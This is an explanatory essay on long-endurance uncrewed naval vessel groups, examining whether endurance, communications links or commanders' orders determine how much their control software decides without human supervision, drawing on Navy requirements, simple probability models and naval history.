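# Long-endurance uncrewed naval vessel groups and how much they decide alone

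## What long-endurance vessel groups are and how they are commanded

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails with no one aboard, steered either remotely by a person or by its own software. The larger ones can stay at sea for weeks, while most aerial munitions fly for minutes or hours. Navies increasingly want to send these larger vessels out in groups, with software dividing the work among them. Does a longer stay at sea give that software more decisions to make, and more time in which no human is watching?

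It seems intuitive that vessel groups with longer endurance must decide more alone. Over several days the weather turns, an engine fails, a fishing fleet drifts across the patrol area, and orders written on Monday no longer suit the situation on Thursday. Somebody or something has to adjust the plan. But people ashore with a working satellite link can do that as well on Thursday as on Monday, so one can also argue that the link and the orders matter and endurance doesn't. Others would cap operating time by law or policy without waiting for the question to be settled.

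An American carrier strike group took a USV along on a deployment for the first time in October 2026, but the Navy didn't disclose which vessel it was or what it carried. In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, Alix Valenti asked what would happen to such vessels if they lost the ship controlling them.

### Vessel classes and endurance

USVs are usually sorted by size. The small class includes the GARC, a 16-foot reconnaissance boat; the Navy launched several from moving ships in March 2025, according to the U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025). Sea Hunter, a medium vessel, is about 41 metres long and displaces 142 metric tons. The Navy uses it and its sister Seahawk as prototypes and as floating sensors for crewed ships, partly to hunt submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025).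 The large class includes Ranger, a prototype from the Pentagon's Overlord programme that is about 194 feet (59 metres) long and displaces 673 metric tons by the Navy's figures. Ranger launched an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021, according to *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* from the defence news site TWZ.

Small uncrewed craft mostly ride on crewed ships and extend those ships' reach. Larger ones leave from the pier and cross oceans by themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explains, so long endurance mainly concerns them. In 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large USV programmes into one, and by April 2026 it had cancelled that programme in favour of a family of medium USVs (MUSVs), ocean-going vessels that carry sensors, weapons or cargo in shipping containers. Gassler and Trinque, the Navy officials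 responsible for buying robotic systems and for surface warfare, told senators in their testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), that the Navy aims to have the first of these vessels in fiscal year 2027.

Endurance is how long a vessel can operate before it must refuel, be repaired or return. The table compares two USVs with two loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that circle over an area until they find a target or an operator picks one. The flight times come from the munitions' makers, AeroVironment and Israel Aerospace Industries. The USVs' endurance is calculated by dividing range by speed. Defence Blog puts the GARC's range at over 400 nautical miles at 30 knots, or over 700 at 6 knots. Sea Hunter's range is 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots.

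| System | Type | Endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 Block 20 | Small loitering munition | More than 20 minutes |
| Harop | Large loitering munition | Up to 9 hours |
| GARC | Small USV | About 13 hours at 30 knots; nearly 5 days at 6 knots |
| Sea Hunter | Medium USV | About 35 days at 12 knots |

Endurance depends heavily on speed. The Navy wants its next medium vessels (MUSVs) to cover at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 metric tons on deck, which would take 100 hours, or just over four days. A GARC moving at 6 knots would outlast that, but the MUSV would also stay out much longer at a lower speed. A newer version of the GARC has a range of roughly 600 to 800 nautical miles at 20 knots, according to Naval News' *New Comet and Chaser USV by BlackSea Technologies*. That is roughly 30 to 40 hours of travel.

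Endurance depends on reliability as well as fuel, because nobody is aboard to change a clogged filter. The *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan*, a draft the Pentagon wrote some time after December 2016 to recruit builders, asked for 90 days of operation without human maintenance. Its reliability target was more modest, requiring the vessel to complete 70 percent of 30-day missions without any loss of capability. Congress has since required builders to run a new medium or large USV's propulsion and electrical systems for 720 hours, or 30 days, without any repair or maintenance before the Navy accepts the vessel.

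### From the order to the engines

Suppose a commander wants four MUSVs to watch the approaches to a strait for four days. The Overlord plan describes most of the steps such an order would go through. The plan lists requirements for industry and doesn't record what vessels later did, but the Navy's newer requirements follow much the same outline.

A commander decides where the group goes, what it looks for and which actions need permission. Staff at an operations centre, ashore or aboard a warship, hold tactical control, which is the authority to direct the vessels' movements and tasks. The Pentagon's planners wanted the staff to hold this control at all times.

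At the control station, where people watch and command the vessels, an operator turns the order into software inputs: waypoints, objectives, and zones to stay inside or avoid. The operator also monitors status reports and alarms, can change the objectives or take over the steering, and authorizes the release of any payload. The planners wanted one person to be able to run one vessel and "ideally" several. By 2025 the Navy was asking for a single station that could control multiple USVs at once, in a solicitation reprinted by the Congressional Research Service.

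Instructions then travel by radio, over a direct line-of-sight link near the control station and generally by satellite beyond the horizon. Overlord vessels needed two encrypted paths to the operations centre and two more to other vessels, and they were to accept directives only from the centre holding tactical control. Nobody decides anything about the mission at this stage, but the link affects how much the operator can see. Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, tested a common military radio between a beach in Virginia and a stationary boat in calm weather. Light traffic, such as commands and status reports, lost about 0.002 percent of its packets at every distance out to seven miles. Maximum throughput fell from more than 45 megabits per second close to shore to about 2.3 at seven miles.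 An operator at the edge of radio range may therefore still be able to stop the vessel and see its position on the chart, but have a much poorer picture of what it is doing.

The group controller is the software that divides tasks among the vessels and directs their movements. It would give each of the four a sector, send one to look at an unidentified contact and spread the others out if one broke down. Scientific Systems, a software company, described its own product of this kind in Seapower's *Advanced Software Enables Coordinated, Autonomous Execution of Complex Maritime Operations*. In the company's account, a single operator sets the mission rules, the intent and the "key authorities", and the boats coordinate among themselves, with no leader whose loss would stop the rest. If a group controller runs at the control station, a failed link leaves each vessel on its own, whereas one that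 runs across the vessels can keep reassigning tasks.

Each vessel's navigation software turns its assigned sector into a course and speed. It has to avoid shoals and other traffic and follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The Overlord planners wanted it to detect every vessel longer than seven metres within six nautical miles, and to follow Rules 11 to 19, which cover who gives way to whom and how to behave in poor visibility. These decisions come up constantly, and waiting for a human to make each one would remove most of the need for the software.

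Below that, machinery software runs the engines, distributes power and cooling, responds to fire and flooding, and schedules any maintenance it can do by itself for quiet periods of the mission. The payload is more strictly controlled, and although a sensor may run unattended, the planners required the operations centre's approval before any vessel attacked a target. They also asked for separate, swappable programs for the mission, the vessel and the machinery, so that one company's navigation software could work under another's mission software. In principle, a commander can therefore give the software a lot of freedom at one level and very little at the next.

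### When contact fails

A vessel's software can detect a broken link only indirectly, when messages stop arriving. Saglam and colleagues explain that the standard method is a heartbeat, a series of small packets sent at regular intervals. If none arrives before a set timeout, the vessel treats the link as dead. Too short a timeout lets a passing delay set off a false alarm, while too long a timeout delays the fallback and leaves the vessel carrying on as though someone were in control. Designers often set the timeout by rule of thumb.

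Suppose the control station sends one heartbeat a second, the link drops each one independently with probability *p*, and the vessel declares the link dead after *n* misses in a row. False alarms then come roughly once every 1/*p*ⁿ seconds. If *p* is 0.047, about the loss that Saglam and colleagues recorded for heavy traffic at seven miles, waiting for five misses instead of three adds two seconds and cuts false alarms from about one every three hours to about one every seven weeks. But real losses cluster. The 4.7 percent loss coincided with a cargo ship crossing the line of sight, and a ship in the way can block every heartbeat for a minute, so a sensible timeout has to be longer than the formula suggests.

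How long a vessel should wait also depends on who is steering it. A few seconds without contact are dangerous for a boat being steered remotely through traffic, but a vessel already following its own route probably loses little by waiting minutes. The Navy's 2025 requirements don't specify a waiting time, so builders and commanders must choose one.

Once the timeout expires, the vessel switches to its lost-link behaviour, which its designers have programmed in advance. The Pentagon has mostly asked for vessels that keep operating. Under the Overlord plan, a vessel in "supervised autonomous control" runs itself except for certain actions that need human approval. In an outage it keeps going but holds those actions until a human approves them. The Navy's 2025 requirements also called for a vessel that could safely continue its mission after losing its link, and in March 2026 the Navy listed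 five days of pre-planned manoeuvres without a connection as a desired feature.

The alternatives all have drawbacks. A vessel that loiters stays where people expect to find it, which suits a short outage, but it is an easy target. Returning to base makes sense after a radio breakdown, but if the vessels also did this under jamming, anyone with a jammer could send the whole group home. Stopping is the simplest response and, in open ocean, perhaps the worst, because a vessel drifting with its engines off is a hazard to traffic and could be seized by whoever reaches it first. According to TWZ, the Navy wants its MUSVs to have an emergency stop that works this way, but an operator has to command it. It is no help after the link is lost unless the vessel can trigger it by itself.

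A vessel that loses its satellite terminal may still reach a nearby vessel in the group by line-of-sight radio, and that vessel could relay its reports. The whole group loses contact only when its last outside link fails.

Losing the control station itself is harder to handle. The Overlord planners wanted commanders to be able to transfer tactical control from one command to another. But on a literal reading, a vessel that accepts directives only from its designated centre would also reject a substitute if that centre sank before the handover, unless someone had named a successor in advance. Gassler and Trinque told senators that crewed ships will assure command of uncrewed ones "under the most challenging combat conditions", which depends heavily on the crewed ships surviving.

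### Emission control

A commander sometimes gives up contact with a vessel on purpose by ordering emission control, which means switching off radio and radar so that an enemy cannot locate the vessel by its signals. TWZ reported that the Navy made this a firm requirement for MUSVs in March 2026. On command, they must cut all radio-frequency emissions and keep operating, and their sensors must have a passive mode.

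Ordered radio silence differs from a lost link because the commander chooses when it happens and can write the orders to suit. The designers have to suspend the heartbeat timeout, or a vessel might turn for home halfway through a silent approach. Receiving a signal reveals almost nothing about a vessel, so a commander may be able to broadcast a recall to a silent group that never answers. A jammer close to the vessel can have the reverse effect, drowning out incoming orders while the vessel's own reports may still get through.

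When a vessel stops transmitting, people ashore cannot tell whether it is still operating or has been sunk or captured. With its radar off, it has to detect other traffic with cameras and other passive sensors, even in fog. The Navy's 2025 requirements called for vessels that adjust their emissions automatically, according to mission requirements that the control station sends. Humans set the policy under that arrangement, but the software may well choose when to go silent, and so partly determine when its supervisors lose track of the vessel.

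### Discretion and unmonitored time

Discretion is the list of decisions the group controller may make without asking a human. Unmonitored time is the number of hours during which no human can both see what the group is doing and intervene.

Under the second definition, time is monitored only if an operator can both see the group and intervene. Hours under full emission control are therefore unmonitored, because the operator can broadcast a recall that the group receives but can't see what the group is doing. Time when the operator could see and intervene but is looking at another screen still counts as monitored, so the definition overstates how closely vessels are watched when one person oversees a dozen of them.

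If the four vessels off the strait have a good satellite link and an order to find and follow anything larger than a trawler, the group controller decides which contacts to chase, which vessel to send and which sector to cover lightly, while an operator watches all of it on a screen. The controller has wide discretion but no unmonitored time. If the same four vessels instead follow a fixed series of waypoints under emission control for four days, no operator can watch them, but the controller has almost nothing to decide. The only real choices left are those the navigation software makes when another ship gets in the way.

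Endurance limits how long a vessel can operate unmonitored, since one with fuel for 100 hours cannot be under way and unwatched for longer than that. The actual unmonitored time may be far shorter, such as 30 minutes if that is how long the link drops during those 100 hours. Endurance does not limit discretion, so a Switchblade could in principle have more freedom to choose a target in its 20 minutes of flight than Sea Hunter has in a month.

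## The case that longer missions widen a controller's discretion

Longer endurance may lead commanders to grant a controller more discretion, although it sets no formal limit on that discretion. The argument is that the longer a group stays at sea, the more often it meets situations its orders don't cover. A vessel has to transmit to ask a human what to do, which compromises its secrecy, and in wartime nobody may be able to answer. Commanders know this before the group sails, so they write broader orders that state what they want achieved and let the group controller decide how to do it.

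The pieces of this argument come from several writers, most of whom were writing about something else.

### How often surprises come

Suppose a vessel group meets one unforeseen event every two days on average, a rate invented for illustration. Suppose also that one event does not change the chance of another. The chance of at least one event in a mission of *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/2).

| Mission length | Average number of events | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one if events come in fives |
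|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 9 hours | 0.19 | 17% | 4% |
| 5 days | 2.5 | 92% | 39% |
| 14 days | 7 | 99.9% | 75% |

The last column drops the assumption of independence, because trouble at sea tends to cluster. One storm can damage an engine, scatter a fishing fleet across the patrol area and leave a yacht sinking. The column keeps the same average but has events arrive five at a time, about once every ten days. Most five-day missions would then pass without incident, but the rest would have five problems at once, perhaps with a vessel already out of action. Clustering therefore makes a long mission less certain to need any unforeseen decisions, but those it does need are likely to be harder.

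The table also applies one rate to every kind of mission, which favors the argument. A munition over a battlefield probably meets surprises much more often than a boat in open ocean. At 100 times the table's rate, the munition would have a 50 percent chance of meeting one within 20 minutes.

The main difference between a five-day mission and a 20-minute flight is how long one set of orders has to last. Five days is as long as 360 such flights. If surprises came at the same rate, the flights would together meet as many as the mission, but commanders could rewrite the orders before each launch.

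### What the orders might not cover

In the mildest case, the four medium vessels are again watching a strait, this time under radio silence, when a fishing fleet drifts into the patrol area. The controller could steer around the boats, leave that sector thinly covered, or send one vessel in to check whether a scout is hiding among them. It can reverse any of these choices within hours, unless a propeller catches a net or a vessel hits somebody. But the check is only useful if the software can tell a trawler from a vessel helping a warship. In Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?*, Peter Asaro of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots questioned whether autonomous vessels can distinguish civilian ships from military ones.

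A boat in distress is a harder case. Ships have a duty to help people in danger at sea, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the unsettled question of how a vessel without a crew could do this. The controller could relay the distress call, wait nearby with lights on, or sail past. Relaying the call breaks the group's radio silence, which it cannot recover that night, and sailing past cannot be undone if the people drown.

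Somebody may also try to board and take a vessel, as Iranian forces did with American-operated Saildrones in 2022. The controller could run, weave so that nobody can climb aboard, erase the vessel's memory, or use force if its orders allow. Running has few drawbacks, but erasing the memory may leave the vessel unable to continue the mission. Mistakenly using force would be the worst error, since the boarders may be coast guards or curious fishermen.

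If one of the four vessels breaks down, the controller could slow the others to stay with it, detach one as a guard, abandon it or sink it. Sinking it is irreversible, and abandoning it may be too if someone else reaches it first. The controller would also have to estimate whether a fault or an attack caused the breakdown. Jonathan Panter's *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023) links this problem to endurance. An aerial drone that survives an attempted hack returns to base within hours, where technicians can examine it, but a vessel may stay at sea far longer with nobody aboard to inspect it, which makes it harder to tell a harmless fault from sabotage. Panter, a political scientist and former surface warfare officer, was writing about how states attribute failures and did not claim that longer missions lead to broader orders.

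A target's status can also change. An enemy warship might surrender or stop to pick up survivors. The controller could keep tracking it and hold fire, which risks losing it, or attack, which can't be undone.

A ceasefire doesn't change how anything at sea looks. Nathan Leys, a lawyer, called this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020). On 8 January 1815, British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's forces at New Orleans after negotiators had signed the treaty meant to end the war. Leys imagined a modern version with the CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a target. If the mine lost contact before a ceasefire, it might still attack a passing warship and wreck the peace talks.

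Orders have far more time to become outdated over two weeks than over 20 minutes, and better sensors on the vessels would not help. But commanders could broadcast news of a ceasefire even to a group that is not transmitting, so the New Orleans problem mainly concerns vessels that can neither send nor receive messages because of jamming or damage.

### What it costs to ask

In peacetime, with a working satellite link, asking is cheap. The argument needs a setting in which it isn't.

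Emission control is one reason for a controller to decide alone. A vessel that has kept silent for three days may give away its position, and perhaps the group's, by sending one question about a fishing boat. Even routine faults can force a choice between staying silent and asking for help. Panter (2023) noted in *Unmanned Ships* that uncrewed vessels may have to hold their stations for weeks or months, compared with hours for aerial drones, and that their equipment is more likely to fail the longer they go without maintenance. If engineers try to fix a fault remotely, the radio traffic can help an enemy find the vessel and gives hackers a way in.

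In a war, the group may lose its communications link, or the ship controlling it may sink. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Thomas Shugart predicts that the United States and China would each try to disrupt the other's communications. Uncrewed craft would then need some autonomy to fight at all. Shugart's reasoning doesn't depend on endurance and would apply equally to a drone that flies for an hour.

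### Why orders might get broader

Armed forces already use "mission command" for subordinates who can't ask for instructions. A commander states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Tim McGeehan, a US Navy officer, argued in *Unmanned Mission Command* for extending this to machines. He wrote that commanders who cannot count on data links must be prepared to give "all subordinates, human and machine, wide latitude to operate". He also thought modern operations were too ambiguous for anyone to write complete instructions in advance.

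McGeehan comes closest to making the full argument. He lists longer endurance among the advantages of autonomous systems that the Navy could waste by controlling them too tightly. But he doesn't say that a two-week mission needs broader orders than a two-hour one, and his case rests mostly on unreliable communications links.

A good statement of intent covers who may make decisions and how to act without further orders, according to a CIMSEC article on command. For the strait, a narrow order might assign each vessel a sector and forbid it to leave. A broad one might require the group to know at all times which warships have passed through, stay out of territorial waters and lose no more than one vessel. The group can adapt to a breakdown or a fishing fleet much more easily under the broad order. But that order also leaves the controller to decide when closing a gap in coverage is worth risking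 a vessel, because no human has specified this.

Leys gives an example of a crewed vessel that had wide discretion while out of contact with its command. In October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of contact for two days when American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. By Leys's account, the submarine already had permission to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. The permission did no harm because the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, correctly judged that the Americans weren't attacking and refused his consent. McGeehan concedes that software may lack such judgement in a novel situation, and compares the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value.

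Naval history gives the argument mixed support. McGeehan recalls that captains who sailed over the horizon once received basic orders and an overall intent, and sometimes conducted diplomacy by themselves. After the submarine telegraph cable arrived, one American admiral complained of becoming "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". Ships could still stay away for months, so the cable must have narrowed their captains' discretion without any change in endurance.

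### Could a controller's choice start a war?

Broad orders matter most in a crisis, when a rival is trying to work out what each movement means. According to Panter, the more a vessel acts by itself, the easier it is to attribute its behaviour to programming, and the harder it is to know whether any human intended a particular act. If one of the four vessels turns towards a Chinese frigate to identify it, the frigate's captain can't easily tell an order from a default setting or a fault. Michael Klare, a scholar of security studies, told Responsible Statecraft that Chinese defence officials would have to assume the worst.

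Others expect uncrewed vessels to reduce tensions, since destroying one kills nobody. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, and a Russian jet brought down a Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023. The United States did not retaliate with force either time. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which found that the loss of a drone tends to draw milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft or ship. Panter replies that this belief may tempt states to send uncrewed vessels closer to a rival's coast.

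Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns attacks *on* uncrewed craft. It offers little reassurance about the case where a controller's discretion matters, when an uncrewed vessel rams or fires on a crewed ship and people may die. Evidence on such attacks is thin. Panter acknowledged in 2023 that navies had used uncrewed vessels too little for anyone to draw firm conclusions. The research organization CNA expected automated systems to be escalatory, but The Forge criticized its report for lacking empirical cases.

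Shugart's proposed remedies include exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems and a way to signal that their operators have lost control. *Uncrewed but Confident* (War on the Rocks, 2024) reports that scenario exercises suggested such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. A loss-of-control signal would also not help when a controller was working normally but made a bad decision.

### Stopping when unsure

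The argument's weakest point is that fear of escalation gives commanders a reason to write narrower orders. A commander could tell the group to stop or withdraw whenever it meets something the orders don't cover. More surprises would then lead to more stops and withdrawals without giving the controller more discretion.

Some evidence suggests that commanders would do something like this, at least with weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects that during a blockade of Taiwan, senior American policymakers would limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation. Panter pointed out in *Unmanned Ships* that the Navy has explicitly promised human control of any uncrewed ship that carries missiles or guns.

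A group that went home at the first surprise could lose much of its mission. At the invented rate of one independent event every two days, it would get an average of 44 hours out of a planned five-day mission. With fuel and supplies for fourteen days, it would average 48 hours, so nine more days of endurance would add only about four hours of work. A navy that pays for long endurance is unlikely to accept that for long. The US Navy's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, described vessels capable of deploying for weeks, either with other ships or independently.

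Pausing takes much less time than going home. If the group moved aside for six hours after each event and then resumed, it would lose about 11 percent of its time. A patrol that counts merchant ships could probably accept that loss, but a group trailing a submarine couldn't, because it would lose the submarine during the pause.

An opponent could also exploit a stop rule. Shugart notes that an adversary may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it has been programmed, and Leys warns that opponents could feed false information to an autonomous weapon to trigger a reaction. Their concerns are broader than stop rules but apply to them too. Once an opponent learned that a fishing boat in the wrong place makes the group leave, it could send one every morning. The opponent would then control how often surprises occurred and when the patrol ended.

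Stopping doesn't always avoid a decision, either. A group that withdraws from a sinking yacht leaves people in the water, and a vessel that stops when strangers approach makes it easier for them to board. The software also needs some judgement to recognize that a situation falls outside its orders. It would not detect a ceasefire if word of it never reached the group. An expiry time on permission to attack would guard against attacks after such a ceasefire better than any instruction to stop when unsure.

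Commanders will probably mix the two approaches, giving the controller broad freedom over routes, sectors and damaged vessels while requiring it to hold fire when in doubt. Longer missions would then widen the controller's discretion mostly over choices the group can reverse. That compromise may not last through a major war, since Shugart expects the pressure of large-scale combat to override self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy.

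It is still unclear how American commanders will write such orders. Seven companies have been testing medium vessels at sea for the Navy since the summer, and the trials are due to end in December 2026. In *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), Josh Richards argued that completing a 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates the engineering, but that learning how commanders can use the vessels when communications degrade will take repeated operations alongside the fleet.

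## The case that communications and orders set discretion, whatever the endurance

The case against giving endurance much weight starts from the fact that an operator may monitor a vessel group with two weeks of fuel for nearly all of that time. Endurance limits how long the group can operate unmonitored, but the communications link determines how long it actually does, and orders determine what the group controller may decide during that time. A commander can change both in an afternoon, without changing the fuel supply, by imposing radio silence or forbidding the vessels to leave their sectors. Naval mines are the extreme example of long endurance with little discretion, since they can wait for months with almost nothing to decide.

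### Mission length and contact

If a mission lasts *T* hours and operators can both see the group and intervene for a share *c* of that time, the unmonitored time is

*U* = *T* × (1 − *c*)

A vessel group that is in contact for 99 percent of a 14-day (336-hour) mission is unmonitored for about 3.4 hours. A single five-day silence during the same mission would leave it unmonitored for 120 hours. At the 99 percent rate, the group would have to stay at sea for 500 days before ordinary link losses added up to 120 hours. A loitering munition that flew for nine hours without a link would also be unmonitored for longer than the group with 99 percent contact would be in two weeks.

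Endurance still matters, because doubling a mission's length doubles its unmonitored time if the share of time in contact stays the same. A 14-day mission is about 1,000 times as long as a 20-minute flight, so the vessel group with 99 percent contact would have about ten times the unmonitored time of a small munition that nobody watched at all. The argument works better for comparing vessels with each other. Going from a four-day mission to a 14-day one multiplies unmonitored time by 3.5, whereas replacing scattered link losses with a five-day silence multiplies it by about 36.

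The share of time out of contact can also change with the length of the mission. An extra week of fuel adds a week that operators can watch if the commander wants silence only for the last night's approach to a strait, but it adds a week of silence if the commander wants to hide the group for its whole patrol.

### Why the longest gap can matter more than the total

Two hundred one-minute link losses total about 3.3 hours, almost as long as a single loss of 3.4 hours. But a vessel at 12 knots travels about 370 metres in a minute and 40 nautical miles in 3.4 hours. An operator can check what happened after each short loss and correct it before the next, whereas during the long loss one bad choice can lead to several more before the operator can step in.

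The difference shows up in how long a problem waits for a human. Suppose an unforeseen event is equally likely at any moment of the mission. Its chance of falling in a gap of length *g* is *g*/*T*, and if it does, contact returns after *g*/2 on average. Adding this up over all the gaps gives an average wait of

(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …) / 2*T*

The average includes events that happen while the link is working, which don't wait at all.

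| Gaps during a 14-day mission | Total unmonitored time | Average wait for a human |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gaps of one minute | 3.3 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| One gap of 3.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 1 minute |
| Five gaps of one day | 120 hours | 4.3 hours |
| One gap of five days | 120 hours | 21 hours |

Because the formula squares each gap, a few long silences raise the average wait far more than many short ones. The last two rows have the same total, but a brief check-in once a day cuts the average wait by four fifths. A commander who can accept the risk of four short transmissions can therefore supervise the vessels much more closely without shortening the mission.

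### Captains, cables and wireless

The telegraph cable's effect on captains is part of a longer history that offers a rough test of this view. Under sail, an admiralty's information was weeks old and its reply took weeks more. Vice Admiral Collingwood wrote his account of the Battle of Trafalgar on 22 October 1805, the day after the fighting. A storm delayed its dispatch until five days after the battle, according to the Friends of HMS Trincomalee, a group devoted to a preserved British frigate, and the news took about two weeks to reach London. Collingwood gave even his messenger, Lieutenant Lapénotière, some discretion, letting him judge how far up the English Channel to sail before continuing by land.

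By 1898, when the United States fought Spain, undersea telegraph cables had changed this in some places but not in others. Washington could reach American ships in Haiti in as little as twelve minutes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting*. In Manila Bay, Rear Admiral George Dewey defeated the Spanish squadron and then cut the cable to Hong Kong. He kept complete control of operations in the bay and sent messages for Washington to Hong Kong by ship. Both forces belonged to the same navy, and the difference in how closely Washington could direct them had little to do with how long their ships could stay at sea. Dewey may not have been trying to escape orders, since cutting the cable also isolated the Spanish garrison that still held Manila.

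The cable is an imperfect test, however, because it reached ports but not ships under way. A captain received orders when he came in for coal or supplies, so greater endurance let a ship go longer without instructions. Steam had meanwhile made warships dependent on coal, which sailing ships had not needed.

Wireless is a better test because it could reach a ship in mid-ocean, which some captains disliked. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) quotes George Clark, the Navy's first civilian radio expert, who recalled that captains feared losing their traditional freedom to act as they thought best once out of sight of land. Clark wrote that they often told the wireless room to "shut down the wireless and not acknowledge calls from shore at all".

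Historians disagree about how far this attitude went. Susan Douglas argued that the US Navy was not the sort of organization to sponsor an invention that threatened autonomy and decentralization. Timothy Wolters replied in *Information at Sea* (2013) that the Navy would and did sponsor such an invention, and that it recognized both radio's potential and its limits at the time. John T. Kuehn, a military historian who reviewed the book, found plenty of evidence in it that the Navy was innovative. Clark's memories don't settle the matter, since captains could have switched off a radio because it threatened their authority or because it barely worked.

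Early naval radio often barely worked. In January 1906 Rear Admiral Robley Evans led his fleet towards the Caribbean with a line of five scouting ships to the east, spaced by radio range. Atmospheric interference sometimes blocked messages for 12 to 14 hours. The cruiser Maryland tried for hours to reach its neighbour Colorado, sending one message twelve times with every word repeated three times, and got no acknowledgment. A third ship about 550 miles away finally relayed it. Evans concluded that scouts could not rely on radio to reach each other or the main body. By the summer of 1907 every surface vessel in the Navy had a radio, but as Howeth notes, control of the fleet from Washington did not quickly follow.

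British experience supports the part of the argument about orders. According to The Strategist's *War at sea 1914-15* (2015), the Royal Navy expected strict obedience from ships in sight of their admiral and initiative from ships out of sight. A captain's discretion could therefore change when the flagship dropped below the horizon, even though his ship's endurance had not changed. Radio disrupted this arrangement, despite being slow and unreliable. In manoeuvres before the First World War, officers repeatedly failed to act because they assumed that a distant superior knew more, sometimes even when they could see that he did not.

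After the failures at Jutland in 1916, the Royal Navy spent the years between the wars trying to restore its captains' initiative, even as its radios improved. In April 1940 Captain Bernard Warburton-Lee signalled that he intended to attack German ships at Narvik, in Norway, at dawn. The Admiralty had a working link and fresh intelligence and could have ordered him to wait, but it replied that only he could judge whether to attack and that it would support whatever he decided.

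Together, these cases suggest that contact lets headquarters narrow a captain's discretion but doesn't force it to. This supports the view that endurance isn't decisive, but it also means the share of time in contact can't predict discretion by itself.

The comparison between captains and software has limits. Captains kept some of their freedom by ignoring signals or turning off the radio, but a group controller can do neither unless its designers or commanders allow it. Commanders would give the software some of the same freedom if they let it choose when to stop transmitting, as the Navy's 2025 requirements contemplated.

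### Vehicles under water

Submerged vehicles are useful for comparison because they lose radio contact even on short trips. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, and the very low frequencies that reach deeper carry little information. Sound travels well under water but is slow and carries far less data than a satellite link.

In a US Navy exercise in 1911, commanders told seven submarines to attack several battleships. Only three attacked, according to the Naval Submarine League, because the other four never received the radio message to begin. The boats had not been away for long, so time at sea does not explain why four did not attack.

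In the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asks whether swarms of cheap vehicles could threaten ships from below as they do from the air. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, answers that they could, but that coordination would be harder because undersea vehicles can't necessarily use radio as aerial ones do.

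An undersea vehicle that spends six hours submerged and out of contact goes unmonitored for nearly twice as long as the surface group does on its 14-day mission with 99 percent contact. This is strong evidence that a short mission can go largely unwatched, but weaker evidence about discretion, since a vehicle following a fixed survey track has few choices to make. The choices could be more serious on armed vehicles. In October 2026 the Australian government announced that it would arm its uncrewed Ghost Shark submarines, which are about 12 metres long.

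Endurance also limits how long a vehicle can stay under water, but orders determine how often it reports. A commander can shorten the gaps between reports by ordering it to surface, at some risk of discovery.

### Time to ask a human

Slow vessels also often have time to consult a person, an advantage that the case for broader discretion tends to leave out. A medium vessel moving at 12 knots that detects a stationary boat six nautical miles ahead has half an hour before reaching it. A munition flying at 100 knots, a speed chosen for illustration, would cover the same distance in under four minutes and the last mile in 36 seconds. Sending a question through a high-orbit satellite and getting the answer back adds only about half a second, so almost all the delay is the time the person takes to think.

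Naval officers noticed the connection between speed and discretion during the First World War. Commodore Charles Le Mesurier, who commanded a light cruiser squadron, wrote that admirals had to leave things to individual initiative in small, very fast ships because "there is no time to make signals". Jutland1916, a website about the battle, quotes him in describing how hard destroyers were to control. Destroyers generally had less endurance than the battleships they accompanied, so in this case the ships with less endurance needed more freedom.

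Palmer's *Command at Sea* traces the same tension across five centuries. Admirals repeatedly hoped that the next advance in communications would let them control their forces, but faster ships and longer-ranged weapons left less time for decisions even as messages travelled faster. Wolters found something similar in the early years of radio, when "the battle space expanded while the time available to make decision shrank".

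Long endurance usually requires low speed, which often reduces how much a vessel needs to decide alone. A GARC that slows from 30 knots to 6 lasts much longer and takes five times as long to reach whatever lies ahead, so an operator has five times as long to decide what it should do.

But a vessel's own speed sets the deadline for a decision only when nothing else is moving faster. A missile travelling at 600 knots from 15 nautical miles away arrives in 90 seconds, however slow its target is. Boarders in a 40-knot speedboat would cross six nautical miles in nine minutes. Extra time also helps only if the vessel can reach an operator. A slow vessel may have half an hour to decide, but it can't use that time to consult anyone if it is under radio silence. A fast boat with a good link can leave nearly every choice to a human, as many of Ukraine's remotely steered boats have done. Low speed therefore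 makes the case for asking a human stronger mainly in peacetime and during the quieter parts of a war.

### Crewed ships as the source of control

The US Navy's official position fits this view fairly well. In their April 2026 testimony, Gassler and Trinque said that crewed ships are to assure command and control even in the hardest combat conditions. In his spoken remarks, Trinque said that combining crewed and uncrewed vessels would make use of "local autonomy without sacrificing the accountability or clear direction" that people associate with command at sea. On this account, the uncrewed vessels have some discretion, but officers can narrow it through the contact that crewed ships maintain.

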